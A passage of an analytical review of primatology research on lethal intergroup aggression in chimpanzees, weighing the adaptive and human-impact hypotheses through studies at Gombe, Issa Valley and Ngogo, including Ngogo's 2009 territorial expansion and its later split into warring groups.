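In 62 of the 99 observed and inferred cases, or 63%, attackers and victim came from different communities. That is a high share given that chimpanzees spend every day among members of their own community and seldom meet anyone else. At Kanyawara, also in Uganda, observers saw encounters with neighbours on 1.9% of the days they followed the chimpanzees. If that were typical, 63% of the killings would have happened on about 2% of the days, and the killing of an outsider would be nearly ninety times as likely on a day with an encounter as a killing within the community would be on an ordinary day. The true figure surely varies a lot between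 sites, but how seldom neighbours meet clearly matters when judging how rare the killings are.

Of the 62 victims from other communities, 32 were infants, 20 were adult males and six were adult females, according to Wilson and Glowacki. Typically, the attacking party had nine males and the victim's side had one female and no males. Attackers sometimes pulled an infant from its mother and let the mother go, although they could apparently have killed her too.

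The adaptive hypothesis predicts these patterns. They don't count directly against the human impact hypothesis, which makes no prediction about the sex of the attackers or the size of their party. Chimpanzees driven to attack by hunger from logging would presumably still attack in gangs and choose isolated victims. But anyone who blames disturbance still has to explain why it produces gangs of males at the border rather than, say, more fights between mothers over food.

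### Crude scores and fed communities

Ferguson replied within days in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*. He accepted the disturbance score as a general index for conservation but thought it predicted violence poorly. In his reading of the field reports, harassment by people and the loss of predators had no bearing on killing, and he found no clear link with hunting either. Damage to the forest does matter, he argued, but it can help or harm the chimpanzees, and a rating from 1 to 4 cannot show which. At Budongo, in Uganda, the trees that grew back after early logging gave them more food than the hardwoods had. Later cutting by pit-sawyers seems only to have harmed the chimpanzees.

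Some of the paper's own figures support him. Across the study communities, the median correlation between pairs of the five ratings was only 0.24, so adding the ratings together can easily hide an effect of one of them.

Most of the authors replied in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, on the science journalist John Horgan's blog. They granted that no single index could be fully satisfactory, but said that theirs put the sites in a sensible order and that they knew of no better one. They also pointed out that Ferguson had offered no measurable alternative. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to show that disturbance causes killing, but it does less to show that disturbance doesn't, because a poor index could miss a real effect.

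Feeding is much easier to measure. Ferguson noted that four of the seven fed communities had killing rates towards the high end of the range. He thought two others unfairly weakened the link between feeding and killing. One was K-group at Mahale. Observers never saw it kill a grown neighbour, and M-group is only suspected of killing its missing males. The other, at Wamba, was a community of bonobos, a different species. The authors objected that dropping K-group would mean discarding data because they didn't fit. They had already analysed chimpanzees without bonobos, and feeding still made no clear difference.

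They concluded that feeding is neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. There was evidence of lethal aggression at seven of the eight chimpanzee sites where researchers had never fed the animals, the exception being Bossou. Researchers had never fed the two communities with the highest rates of killing. Members of Gombe's Mitumba community committed all their observed and inferred killings after feeding there had stopped, although the authors suspect one earlier infanticide.

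This refutes Power's claim that feeding at Gombe and Mahale created the behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that feeding makes killing more frequent. Smoking, for example, causes most cases of lung cancer even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. The milder claim has to be tested statistically, and only two of the ten chimpanzee sites had a history of feeding.

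### Crowded forests and a killing in the savannah

Wilson and colleagues treat density as a sign of natural plenty. Ngogo, where the forest is very productive and urine samples show that the chimpanzees are well nourished, has 4.5 chimpanzees per square kilometre. Fongoli, where food is sparse, has 0.37. Ferguson objected that people can also raise density, by attracting chimpanzees to one place or by destroying the forest around it, so an effect of density on killing might be due to human disturbance.

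The 2014 paper found no significant relation between density and the disturbance scores. This is only a partial answer, because a comparison of 18 communities was likely to detect only a strong relation. Ferguson also doubts that the scores measure the relevant disturbance. In particular, it is unclear whether they count land clearing outside a park, which can push chimpanzees into the park.

The anthropologist Robert Sussman and the primatologist A. R. Halloran make the same point in ProSocial World, using the example of Tonkolili in Sierra Leone. They call its density of two chimpanzees per square kilometre "staggering" and suspect that deforestation, some of it more than 100 kilometres away, is the cause. The example shows how hard it is to include distant causes in a score for human disturbance. It is less convincing as an example of crowding, since the median density among the communities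 in the 2014 comparison was 3.3 chimpanzees per square kilometre. What matters is presumably the number of chimpanzees relative to the available food, which nobody has measured consistently across sites.

A later case comes from the other end of the range. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* (Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues, 2023) describes the first observed killing between communities in a savannah landscape. It happened on 4 June 2020 in the Issa Valley in western Tanzania, where 27 chimpanzees live across at least 39 square kilometres of woodland and grass, or about 0.7 per square kilometre.

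Eight males, four of them adults, were near the edge of their range when they met an unfamiliar female with a male infant aged two or three. Five of the males bit and pulled at the infant until he died, and an adolescent castrated him. The mother tried repeatedly to get him back and left with minor injuries. The males did not eat the body, and they stayed within 800 metres of the spot for at least three hours, grooming and feeding.

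Drummond-Clarke and colleagues correctly conclude that low density does not rule out killing between communities, but density could still affect the rate. For a community with Issa's density and seven to ten males, the best model from 2014 gives a 20% to 25% chance of at least one killing in four years, so the killing at Issa was only mildly surprising under that model.

One killing in four years of close observation is a rate of 0.25 a year, about the same as the median of 0.24 at other long-term sites. Drummond-Clarke and colleagues recognise that this comparison is weak. One killing in four years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 160 years to more than one a year.

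The setting of the attack may explain more than the rate does. It took place in a strip of forest with fruiting trees, during a season when food was scarce elsewhere. Savannah chimpanzees may be sparse on average but still meet their neighbours at the few good feeding sites. If so, the number of animals that depend on the same patch would predict killing better than density over the whole range. Ferguson could also cite this attack in support of his view, because the attackers were near valuable food at a time of shortage. People affect Issa too, since they set most of the grass fires that burn more than three-quarters of the landscape each year.

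### Ten violent years

Ferguson's most interesting objection is that the killings were concentrated in a few years. Counting both observed and inferred cases, he found that members of other communities had killed 29 grown chimpanzees, 23 males and six females. Seventeen of them (59%) died in ten study years, during the Gombe war of the 1970s and at Ngogo between 2002 and 2006, a rate of 1.7 deaths a year. The other twelve died over the remaining 416 study years, or about one every 35 study years.

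He also noticed that only four communities had rates above 0.2 killings a year. Three of them took part in the Gombe and Ngogo conflicts, and the fourth was at Budongo, where almost all the recorded victims were infants. Without these four, he argued, killing rates would no longer be related to the number of males or population density.

Dropping the highest values will weaken almost any relation, so that test is harsher than it sounds. But the objection has some force, because killings in the same war are not independent events. Eighteen communities with two wars among them contain less information than 99 independent killings would. The study corrected for counts that vary more than chance predicts and repeated the analysis without Ngogo, but not without both Ngogo and Gombe.

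Their reply did not address the ten years directly. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, offers a partial answer by comparing killing to predation. A predator may catch few animals a year and still exert strong selection on how its prey behave. Rare killing can matter in the same way if each killing has large enough consequences. This argument correctly removes an objection, but researchers still have to show that the consequences are large.

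In a second post, Horgan's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, Ferguson tried to calculate whether killing weakens rival communities. He subtracted males killed by their own community from males killed by outsiders. Leaving out nine of the violent years, outsiders killed nine grown males and members of the same community killed eight, a net gain of one. Outsiders also killed four infants known to be male, while members of the same community killed eight, which turns the gain into a loss of three. The violent years add a gain of twelve, for a total of nine fewer rivals in 426 years.

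The subtraction makes sense only if killings inside a community are part of the same strategy as killings outside it. A male who kills a competitor in his own community may gain mates even though the community loses a defender, and the 2014 analysis deliberately covers both kinds of killing. The infant figures are also skewed, because observers usually knew the sex of victims from their own study community but usually not that of victims from outside it. The calculation does show how few deaths support the specific claim that males kill to reduce rival coalitions.

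### The sexes of the infants

Ferguson drew another argument from the infant killings. If killing serves to weaken rival males and win mates, attackers should kill male infants from other communities, who would grow up to be opponents, and spare females, who might one day join them. Within their own community, they should spare males, who will defend it. Where observers knew the infant's sex, attackers had killed four males and four females from other communities, and nine males and seven females from their own. Ferguson counts 13 of these deaths as contradicting the predictions and 11 as fitting them.

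We would expect this if attackers ignored sex. The sample is also very small, and the sex of most of the infants from other communities is unknown. The reply did not address this point, but the original paper predicts only that attackers will choose young infants. Infants are easy to kill, and a mother who loses one of either sex becomes fertile again sooner. Both male and female infants would also have grown up to eat food near the border.

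The figures are therefore evidence against the narrow idea that males kill infants to remove future fighters, but they barely affect the broad hypothesis. Because the broad hypothesis can explain the killing of males, females and infants, inside and outside the community, by a different benefit in each case, it is hard to refute by counting victims and needs evidence that those benefits exist.

### Ferguson's site-by-site history

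Ferguson instead reads every report of territorial and violent behaviour from a site, works out when the behaviour changed, and compares those changes with what people were doing in the area. He expects the same connections to appear at different sites, and thinks a few general scores would miss them. *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (Ferguson, 2023) applies this method across the African research sites, with long sections on Gombe, Mahale and Kibale.

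The book's main hypothesis is that human disturbance leads to killing between chimpanzee communities mostly when it gives them more reason to fight over food, as Ferguson had already argued in *Born to Live*. He does not think that disturbance alone makes chimpanzees violent. His other hypothesis, "display killing", covers many deaths that competition for food cannot explain. When the male hierarchy is unstable, an especially aggressive male may kill to assert his status. The victim is often an infant in his own community, even though killing it goes against his reproductive interests. This instability may or may not result from human disturbance.

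Wilson and colleagues, who wrote the 2014 paper, had already criticised the method before the book came out. They wrote that without clear definitions and statistical tests, it risks "cherry picking and special pleading". The list of disturbances Ferguson gave Horgan (2025), in *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, shows why they worry. It includes feeding, habitat loss, human diseases, deliberate killing, population crashes, the release of captive chimpanzees, playback experiments and climate change.

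With a list that long, anyone looking back will find some disturbance before almost any killing. Suppose that each year a site has a 50% chance of experiencing at least one item on the list, independently of other years. Then 87.5% of killings will have a disturbance in the three years before them, even if disturbance has no effect on killing. To test whether it has an effect, one would also have to check how often disturbances occurred in the three years before periods without killings.

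The histories are still useful. They can rule out causes, as the order of events at Gombe does, and they can uncover mechanisms that a score hides, such as the two kinds of logging at Budongo. The obvious way to settle the dispute would be to combine the methods in a study that neither side has done. Researchers who did not know when the killings happened would code each year at each site for particular changes in food and land, and then test whether killings followed.

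The book has not ended the argument. The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky, quoted by Horgan, called it "superb" and said that it demolishes "the supposed inevitability of chimpanzee proto-warfare". But the 2014 comparison did not test whether such violence is inevitable, and Wrangham also rejects that idea. Glowacki, writing the year after the book appeared, still cites the 2014 data as showing that chimpanzee aggression is "unrelated to human impacts". That claim is too strong, because the data show only that killing was unrelated to three rough measures of human disturbance. This is a serious problem for the human impact hypothesis, but it does not rule out more specific effects.

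### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Part of the disagreement is about what "adaptive" means. The authors remarked that Ferguson seemed to agree with them, since he too explains killing by competition for resources. Ferguson answered that he agrees only in the loose sense that any behaviour that gets an animal food is adaptive. In the strict sense, an adaptation is a trait that natural selection shaped for a particular function. Ferguson denies that chimpanzees have an inborn tendency to kill outsiders whenever they can do so at little risk to themselves, even when there is no immediate conflict over food.

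The two views predict different timing. If chimpanzees kill because they are short of food, attacks should cluster in lean periods or around contested trees. If they have a standing tendency to kill when the odds are good, attacks should occur when opportunities arise, and may be more common when food is abundant and males can travel in large parties, as Wrangham suggested in 2006. Comparing average rates per community can't distinguish the two views, because the averages contain no information about conditions on the day of an attack or in the months before it.

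The comparison also cannot show that killers leave more offspring. The team acknowledged in its reply that whether the violence is adaptive is "a question for which we do not yet have a definitive answer". To answer it, researchers would need to know which males took part in attacks and how many offspring they had. In 2014 only a few sites had such records, and nobody had yet analysed them. The team relied instead on indirect evidence that larger territories help females breed faster, and on what happened at Ngogo after its males had killed many of their neighbours.

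## The Ngogo expansion of 2009: did killing neighbours pay?

The chimpanzees of Ngogo live in Kibale National Park in Uganda, where researchers have followed them almost every day since 1995. Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 members of neighbouring communities, 13 of whom lived to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into the northeastern area, as Mitani, Watts and Amsler reported the following year. This enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

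The expansion suggested that killing neighbours could win land, but natural selection favours this only if the extra land leads to more offspring. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared births and infant deaths at Ngogo before and after the expansion.

### From dead neighbours to new land

The best evidence that the killings helped is that Ngogo expanded into the area where most of its victims had lived. But Ngogo had 154 members in early 2010, more than three times the usual size, and a community that large might have driven a small neighbour away without killing anyone.

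At Taï, chimpanzees do seem to gain land mostly through numbers. Lemoine, Boesch and colleagues (2020), in *Group dominance increases territory size and reduces neighbour pressure in wild chimpanzees*, used records of four communities from 1997 to 2016. Larger communities had larger territories and came under less pressure from their neighbours. To measure pressure, the researchers scored each encounter higher if it happened near the centre of the territory or in a place the residents used heavily, then multiplied the average score by the frequency of encounters. A community's territory grew when it gained males, but the community's total size was a better predictor, perhaps because females at Taï help to defend the land. Killing is rare there, so a community can evidently gain land without it. An earlier study at Gombe found no relation between the number of males and territory size.

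In their 2022 review, Lemoine and colleagues describe two communities at Taï that lost their males. One community disappeared, probably because of poaching, and its neighbours expanded into what seems to have been its land. This supports the idea that removing rivals opens up territory, whoever removes them. The other community survived for three years without an adult male, and its females kept patrolling and held on to part of their range.

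Killing 13 neighbours therefore probably made it easier for the Ngogo chimpanzees to take the northeast. We don't know how much of that land they could have taken by chasing their neighbours off without killing them.

### More births and fewer infant deaths

The chimpanzees began using the new land in June 2009. To allow for the length of a pregnancy, Wood and colleagues started the "after" period eight months later, on 1 February 2010.

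| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The researchers estimated each female's yearly chance of giving birth, taking her age into account, because births could have risen simply because the community had more females, or more females in their prime. This chance was 2.3 times as high after the expansion (95% interval 1.3 to 4.0). With two-year periods instead of three-year ones, the estimate was 2.75 (95% interval 1.4 to 5.2).

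The data are good evidence that infant survival improved, but the size of the improvement is harder to measure. At any given age, an infant's risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, with an interval from 1.5 to 21.5. The interval is wide because few infants died; a 41% risk for 15 infants and an 8% risk for 37 would produce only about nine deaths in total. With two-year periods, the interval runs from 1.5 to 108.

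The estimated rise from 2.2 to 7.4 surviving offspring combines more births with better infant survival. Both figures are projections for a female who lives to 50 and reproduces under the same conditions all her life. Working backwards from the death rates gives about 3.7 births under the earlier conditions and 8.0 under the later ones. Births therefore slightly more than double, and the share of infants who survive rises from 59% to 92%, together multiplying her surviving offspring by about 3.4.

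Few females would ever reach either total. *Human uniqueness?*, a comparison of chimpanzees with small-scale human societies, reports that only about 10% of chimpanzees live long enough to have all the offspring they potentially could, and that wild females who do average 7.3 births. Ngogo's rate was about half that average before the expansion and only about 10% above it afterwards, so much of the contrast comes from how badly the females were doing before they got the land.

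### Other explanations for the baby boom

Higher infant mortality can't explain the rise in births at Ngogo after the expansion, because infants were surviving better. A high birth rate can be a sign that many infants are dying, since mothers who lose one become fertile again sooner. Wood and colleagues also checked whether infant deaths before the expansion had left unusually many females free to conceive when the later period began, and found that this did not account for the increase.

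Food was a more serious alternative explanation, since the fruit supply at Ngogo had been growing over the long term. The researchers compared the monthly share of trees in fruit during the 36 months before and the 36 months after the expansion, and found no increase. Their test statistic implies a decline, since a randomly chosen month from before the expansion would have a larger share of trees in fruit than one from after it about 64% of the time. These trees stood in the old territory, according to Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births*. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether food had improved for reasons unrelated to the new land, but an incomplete one, because the share of trees in fruit does not measure how much fruit each tree bears.

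The poor years before the expansion are a harder problem. If Ngogo's mothers were doing badly because the community had outgrown its territory, they needed more land. But disease or bad luck could also have caused a few bad years, and then births and survival would have recovered without new land. There was one expansion and no control group. Records from Kanyawara, in the same forest, would help. If births and infant survival rose there in the same years, the cause probably affected the whole forest.

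The researchers had also noticed the boom before they analysed it. Wood called it "very obvious to the field workers" in Live Science's *A decade-long chimp war ended in a baby boom for the victors*. When people test a pattern they have already seen in the same animals, the usual statistics understate how easily chance could have produced it. Wood said the improvement in survival was unexpected, which would make that result more convincing, but his co-author Kevin Langergraber recalls that they had noticed the improvement beforehand too.

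### How land could produce surviving infants

Wood and colleagues think the new land gave mothers more food and reduced competition within the community. This is plausible because female chimpanzees compete for fruit. *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees* notes that the resulting aggression, and the way females spread out to avoid one another, are linked to their reproductive success. Better-fed mothers should conceive more easily and raise healthier infants.

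Infants may also have been safer because fewer hostile neighbours were left to kill them, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. In the three years before the expansion, infants at Ngogo still had a 41% chance of dying, even though most of a decade of killing should already have made the neighbours much weaker. Perhaps the danger fell only when the border moved. Food seems the better explanation for most of the change, and it also accounts for the extra births.

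Evidence from two other sites also links territory to reproduction. At Gombe, chimpanzees weighed more when their community's territory was larger, and females gave birth at shorter intervals and lost fewer infants. At Taï, females had shorter intervals between births when they lived in larger territories or in communities with more males. The intervals were longer when pressure from neighbours was high, and infants whose mothers had been under such pressure during pregnancy were less likely to survive. These findings make it less likely that the boom at Ngogo was a coincidence, though they don't connect the benefits to killing.

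*Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences*, a review of conflict between animal groups, points out that all of this evidence is correlational. A rich patch of forest could support both a large community and healthy mothers. Experiments have ruled out that sort of explanation in a cichlid fish, where repeated conflict with outsiders reduced reproduction. In Tasmanian native hens, however, pressure from neighbours has no effect on breeding success.

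Land won by killing can be lost again, as it was at Gombe. Kasekela's range shrank from 17 square kilometres after the war to 9.6 by 1981, according to Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues. By wiping out Kahama, Kasekela had removed a buffer between itself and stronger communities to the south. Ngogo's good years may not have lasted either, because the community later split into warring factions, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026). Projecting three good years over a female's whole life therefore gives something closer to an upper limit than to a typical benefit.

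### Old farms in the forest

In *Scale and Geopolitics at Ngogo*, a chapter of his 2023 book, Ferguson argues that people caused the Ngogo community's extraordinary growth. He does not dispute that Ngogo killed its neighbours and expanded, only that the situation was natural. Some of the community's best food grows in old farm clearings. People also destroyed a lot of forest nearby, and the loss of habitat inside the park was not reversed until 1992, three years before the current research began. In his account, these changes sharply increased the number of chimpanzees at Ngogo, which led up to the killings and made them possible. He also describes pressure from neighbours to the south and west, who were more exposed to the recent loss of forest.

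Wood and colleagues answer that Ngogo's forest is relatively undisturbed and that nobody lives along the edge of the territory. This does not really address the argument about history, because a forest where nobody lives today can still owe its food supply to farms that people abandoned decades ago. The researchers' own finding that fruit had increased over the long term would also fit a forest that is growing back.

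Ferguson's account explains why Ngogo had so many males better than it explains why they attacked. If pressure from the south and west drove them to fight, it is odd that 13 of the 21 victims lived in the northeast. The Ngogo males may have expanded where resistance was weakest, but then the victims' weakness matters as much as the pressure, as the adaptive account predicts.

The birth records give Ferguson some support on hunger. Urine samples suggest good nutrition, but females who reproduce at half the usual rate and lose two infants in five may well be short of food. Competition for food could therefore have been intense before the expansion, even in a very productive forest. Whether people or nature caused the crowding matters for what one can infer about the past, though not for whether the killing benefited the community, because a community enlarged by old farms might have gained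 far more from its neighbours than chimpanzees normally could.

### Who gained and who paid

Males did nearly all the killing, and on average they gained from the extra births because males of the community fathered all the offspring at Ngogo. The free-rider problem remains, because a male who never went near the border could also father infants.

The birth and death rates imply about nine surviving infants from the three years before the expansion and 34 from the three years after, a gain of 25. For a rough calculation, suppose that 25 males shared this gain equally and that each male who helped was responsible for one twenty-fifth of it. Each helper would have added one infant to the community's total, but his own share of that infant would be only 0.04. Unless helpers get something extra, selection would favour helping only if it reduced a male's expected number of other offspring by less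 than 0.04.

Males who take part may well gain something beyond the benefit shared by the whole group. Lemoine and colleagues' review cites an analysis of patrols at Ngogo in which a male's reproductive success, relative to others, depended both on how many patrols he joined and on how many males took part overall. The effect of overall participation fits the idea that everyone gains from a strong community. The effect of a male's own patrols suggests a private benefit, but healthy, high-ranking males may simply patrol more and also father more infants. To test for a private benefit, researchers would have to check whether the males who took part in the killings fathered more of the infants born after 2009.

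The attackers seem to face modest risk and physical stress. About 30% of patrols meet neighbours and 10% lead to violent fights, according to Arizona State University's *ASU-led study shows how working together on patrols benefits chimps* (2017). On patrol, the males' levels of testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol are about 25% higher than normal.

The neighbours suffered most of the harm. By one estimate, their death rate from Ngogo's attacks was between 1.5 and 17 times the rates of killing in human hunter-gatherer and farming populations. Lemoine and colleagues caution that this may be too high, because nobody knew exactly how many chimpanzees the neighbouring community had. The survivors also lost 6.4 square kilometres of land, enough for about 29 chimpanzees at Ngogo's density of 4.5 per square kilometre. *Fitness consequences of outgroup conflict*, a review covering many species,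 reports that groups that lose territory may face poorer food, unfamiliar ground and a greater risk from predators.

No researcher has measured how many offspring the displaced chimpanzees went on to have. Popular Science's *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom* mentions this as something scientists could now study. Wood told Live Science that he expects the winners to gain at the losers' expense, with no overall increase in chimpanzees. Selection could still favour killing, because a tendency can spread while the population stays the same size or even shrinks.

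### From a present benefit to past selection

When the study came out, Langergraber said, "These fitness benefits suggest that this is an evolved, adaptive behavior." The benefits make this more likely, but the study did not test whether males differ in an inherited tendency to attack, or whether killing usually brought such benefits in the past. Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 comparison and was not involved in the Ngogo study, was more cautious. He told Live Science that the results support the idea that killing neighbours is adaptive "under certain conditions".

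Those conditions may be rare. Outside the two warlike sequences that Ferguson described to Horgan, most killings are isolated, and an isolated killing may win no land. Researchers chose to study Ngogo's reproduction after an unusually large community had carried out an unusually successful campaign, so its gains don't show the average gain from an attack. That average could still be positive, because attackers risk so little, but nobody has estimated it.

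In *Born to Live*, Ferguson also doubts that selection could work as the adaptive account requires. Females move between communities generation after generation, so males who attack their neighbours may be fighting their own uncles, cousins and nephews. He notes that in genetic comparisons, the males of a community were no more closely related to each other than the females were, or only slightly more so. This weakens any argument that males fight to benefit close relatives in their group, but not the simpler argument that a male gains by fathering more infants himself. Some of his victims may be distant relatives, but his own offspring carry far more of his genes.

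Ferguson also argues that killing one enemy male would make little difference, because community sizes fluctuate so much anyway. He cites Gombe, where a few maturing Kasekela males supposedly stopped the advance of their southern neighbours. But this example works at least as well against him, because it implies that losing a few males can let an invasion succeed.

His most difficult question is why selection would give chimpanzees a bias towards attack, when an open disposition would let them choose violence, avoidance or tolerance according to what works best. Part of the answer may be that chimpanzees could hardly find out what works best. Ngogo's males made their first recorded kill in 1998, but the extra infants only began to arrive in 2010, so no male could have learned from those births that the attacks led to more offspring. Something more immediate must have kept the males going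 back to the border, such as excitement, fear of strangers, the example of older males or the company of friends. Selection could have shaped such motives. A learned tradition could also have kept the attacks going, but it would have had to last for years without any visible reward in offspring.

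## The split at Ngogo, 2015 to 2024: the smaller group attacks

Six years after the Ngogo chimpanzees took their neighbours' land, their own community began to divide. By 2018 it had split into two groups, which the researchers call Western and Central. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the smaller group then attacked the larger one 24 times over seven years, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

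### Loose clusters in one community

The study draws on 30 years of birth and death records, 24 years of social records and ten years of GPS tracks. Observers followed each adult male for two or three months a year and noted whom he travelled with, sat near and groomed, according to Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026). An algorithm then sorted the chimpanzees into clusters whose members spent more time together than chance would predict.

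In most years it found between two and four clusters. A Western and a Central cluster persisted, but 29% of the chimpanzees changed cluster from one year to the next. If all of them were equally likely to move, fewer than one in five would have stayed in the same cluster for five years. They also mated across clusters. Of the infants born between 2004 and 2014 whose parents the researchers could identify, 44% had parents from different clusters. Random mating between two clusters of equal size would give 50%.

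Ngogo was one community, and the evidence for that is better than at Gombe, though there were a few early signs of trouble. Three males stayed together whichever cluster they were in, and they later became the core of the Western group. Zimmer (2026), in the New York Times, also mentions an Eastern cluster, which sided with Central but seems to have stayed out of the fighting.

### From a chase to a border

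On 24 June 2015, Aaron Sandel was with a Western party near the middle of the territory when it heard other Ngogo chimpanzees close by. Normally the two parties would have met and groomed. This time the Western chimpanzees went quiet and touched each other for reassurance, as if they had heard strangers, then ran. The Central chimpanzees chased them. Sandel's colleague John Mitani, who was following the Central party, remembers screaming and fighting before the Western side fled. Sandel told Michigan Public's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026) that the two sides then avoided each other for six weeks, which nobody had seen before.

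The observers first took this for a fluke, but *When Former Friends Become Enemies* reports that three statistical methods all placed the sharpest change in the social records in the same year, 2015. Modularity, the measure of cliquishness that Feldblum used at Gombe, rose sharply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Five adult males and one adult female die; a cluster of only future Western males appears for the first time |
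| March 2015 | Last conception of an infant with parents from both sides |
| 2015 | A male called Jackson deposes the alpha male |
| 24 June 2015 | Central chimpanzees chase Western ones |
| 2016 | Western males patrol against Central for the first time, with two Central males among them |
| January 2017 | A respiratory epidemic kills 25 chimpanzees |
| Later in 2017 | Western males badly injure Jackson |
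| 2018 | The last friendly contacts end and the killing begins |

Central males made their first patrol against the Western side in 2017. By then the two ranges overlapped about as much as those of unrelated neighbours, and the middle of the old territory had become a border. A few Central females and infants joined the Western chimpanzees at fig trees until 2018. Counting only chimpanzees aged 12 or over, the Western group had 10 males and 22 females that year, and the Central group had 30 males and 39 females. The University of Texas at Austin gives totals, including the young, of 83 for the Western group and 107 for the Central group.

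### The killings and the missing males

Observers saw six of the seven killings of mature males and 14 of the 17 killings of infants, and inferred the others from strong evidence. In every observed case, several Western chimpanzees attacked while on patrol in Central's range. They began killing infants in 2021.

Another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared between 2021 and 2024. None had looked ill when last seen, and males don't move to other communities, so the Western group probably killed many of them. If it killed all 14, Central lost 21 males to violence in seven years. Central had 30 males aged 12 or over in 2018, but some of the missing were younger than that at the time, so not all of the 21 were among those 30.

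Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives the death rate from the confirmed attacks as 3,376 per 100,000 a year, more than 30 times the median for other chimpanzee populations. That means a group of about 100 lost between three and four members a year. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one group's worst years against long stretches of ordinary life elsewhere. Kahama, at Gombe, very likely lost five of its seven males to attacks within about four years, a worse rate in a much smaller community.

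After the study's data ended, further attacks in 2025 and early 2026 killed an adult male, an adolescent male and two infants, bringing the toll to 28 by April 2026, according to the Reuters report in Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026). All the victims belonged to Central. The Western group has apparently lost nobody, and it has overtaken Central in both numbers and territory. The attacks therefore seem to have benefited the Western group as a whole. A comparison of births and infant deaths, like the one Wood and colleagues made for the 2009 expansion, would show whether the attacks also led to more surviving offspring.

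### Why the community divided

Sandel and colleagues suggest several causes, including the community's size. Ngogo had almost 200 members and about 30 adult males. Thirty males form 435 pairs, compared with 28 among the eight males of a typical community, and no chimpanzee can keep up good relations with that many companions. But the community had been very large for years, so its size better explains why it was prone to splitting than why the split began in 2015.

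A large community also needs more food. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*, Miquel Llorente, a psychologist at the University of Girona, suggested that pressure on resources may have forced the split, and complained that the study had not examined this. Sandel told Mongabay that his first hunch was that food wasn't short, but that teams were studying the question.

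Changes in territory and population give Llorente's hypothesis some support. The 2009 expansion enlarged the territory by 22%, to about 35 square kilometres, but the community then grew by about 30%. By 2015 there was probably slightly less land per chimpanzee than in the poor years before the expansion. Land is only a rough guide to food, since a good fruit crop can make up for a smaller area, but the hypothesis is worth testing properly.

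Competition for mates is harder to assess. The last infant with parents from both clusters was conceived three months before the chase, which is weak evidence that the clusters stopped mating with each other before they fell out. About a dozen infants were born each year after the expansion. If 44% of them had parents from both clusters, such a conception would happen only every two or three months on average, so a three-month gap could easily be chance. The end of mating between the clusters may have resulted from the break.

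The timing of the 2014 deaths fits the split, since they removed more than a tenth of the adult males a year before the chase. Two of the six dead chimpanzees had shown signs of illness, but the cause is unknown. Jacob Negrey, who co-wrote the study, told Larson (2026), in *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'*, that these males had strong ties throughout the community. Without them, the clusters may have had too few friends in common to stay together. This is plausible, but Sandel says researchers still need statistical ways to tell which individuals hold a network together.

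Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* lists the deaths of such males among the parallels with Gombe. That parallel is weak because the male who died just before the separation at Gombe was not an important link. The change of alpha male is a better parallel. Gombe's males were also contesting the top rank when they began to separate, and such contests make male chimpanzees more aggressive and more likely to avoid each other. At Ngogo, Jackson had belonged to the Western cluster but moved to the Central one as he rose in rank, which may have added to the tension. However, alpha males also regularly lose their position in communities that don't divide.

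The epidemic of January 2017 may have made the separation permanent. The dead included four adult males and ten adult females, and one of those males was among the last Western chimpanzees to keep up relations with Central. The epidemic can't have started the separation, because it came a year and a half after the chase.

Researchers can't separate these causes using a single split. The records show the order of events, but not whether the community would have held together if the older males had lived or Jackson had lost. Michael Wilson accepts that social ties shifted but wants to know why. More cases will be slow to arrive, because genetic evidence suggests that a community splits only about once in 500 years. All the chimpanzee communities in Wilson's 2014 comparison together supplied only 426 years of observation.

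The females' behaviour may be part of the explanation. Ana María Fidalgo, who heads the Spanish Primatology Association, criticised the study for focusing on males. Sandel and Watts (2021), in *Lethal Coalitionary Aggression Associated with a Community Fission in Chimpanzees*, had already suggested that competition between females contributed, after several Western females joined in a killing. Females at Ngogo seldom fight each other, according to *Effects of infant age and sex, and maternal parity*, but they can compete for fruit without fighting over it.

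### Ten males against thirty

At Ngogo, the smaller group started every attack that observers saw. A model based only on total numbers would have predicted that the larger group would attack, because under Lanchester's square law 30 males have nine times the fighting strength of 10. At Taï, greater numbers do seem to help a group win land.

Whole communities never meet in battle, however, so what matters is how many chimpanzees on each side are present and willing to fight. That number can be very different from the size of the community, as it was when a Central male called Basie was killed in June 2019. A patrol of about 13 Western adults arrived towards dusk, according to Larson. Western had only about ten males of fighting age, so some of the 13 must have been females. A large Central party was feeding in the trees. Some of the Western chimpanzees climbed up and harassed it, and it scattered,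 according to El Litoral's *Científicos observan que los chimpancés de Ngogo comienzan a asesinarse entre ellos*. Three adults surrounded Basie, he jumped to the ground, and ten chimpanzees piled onto him.

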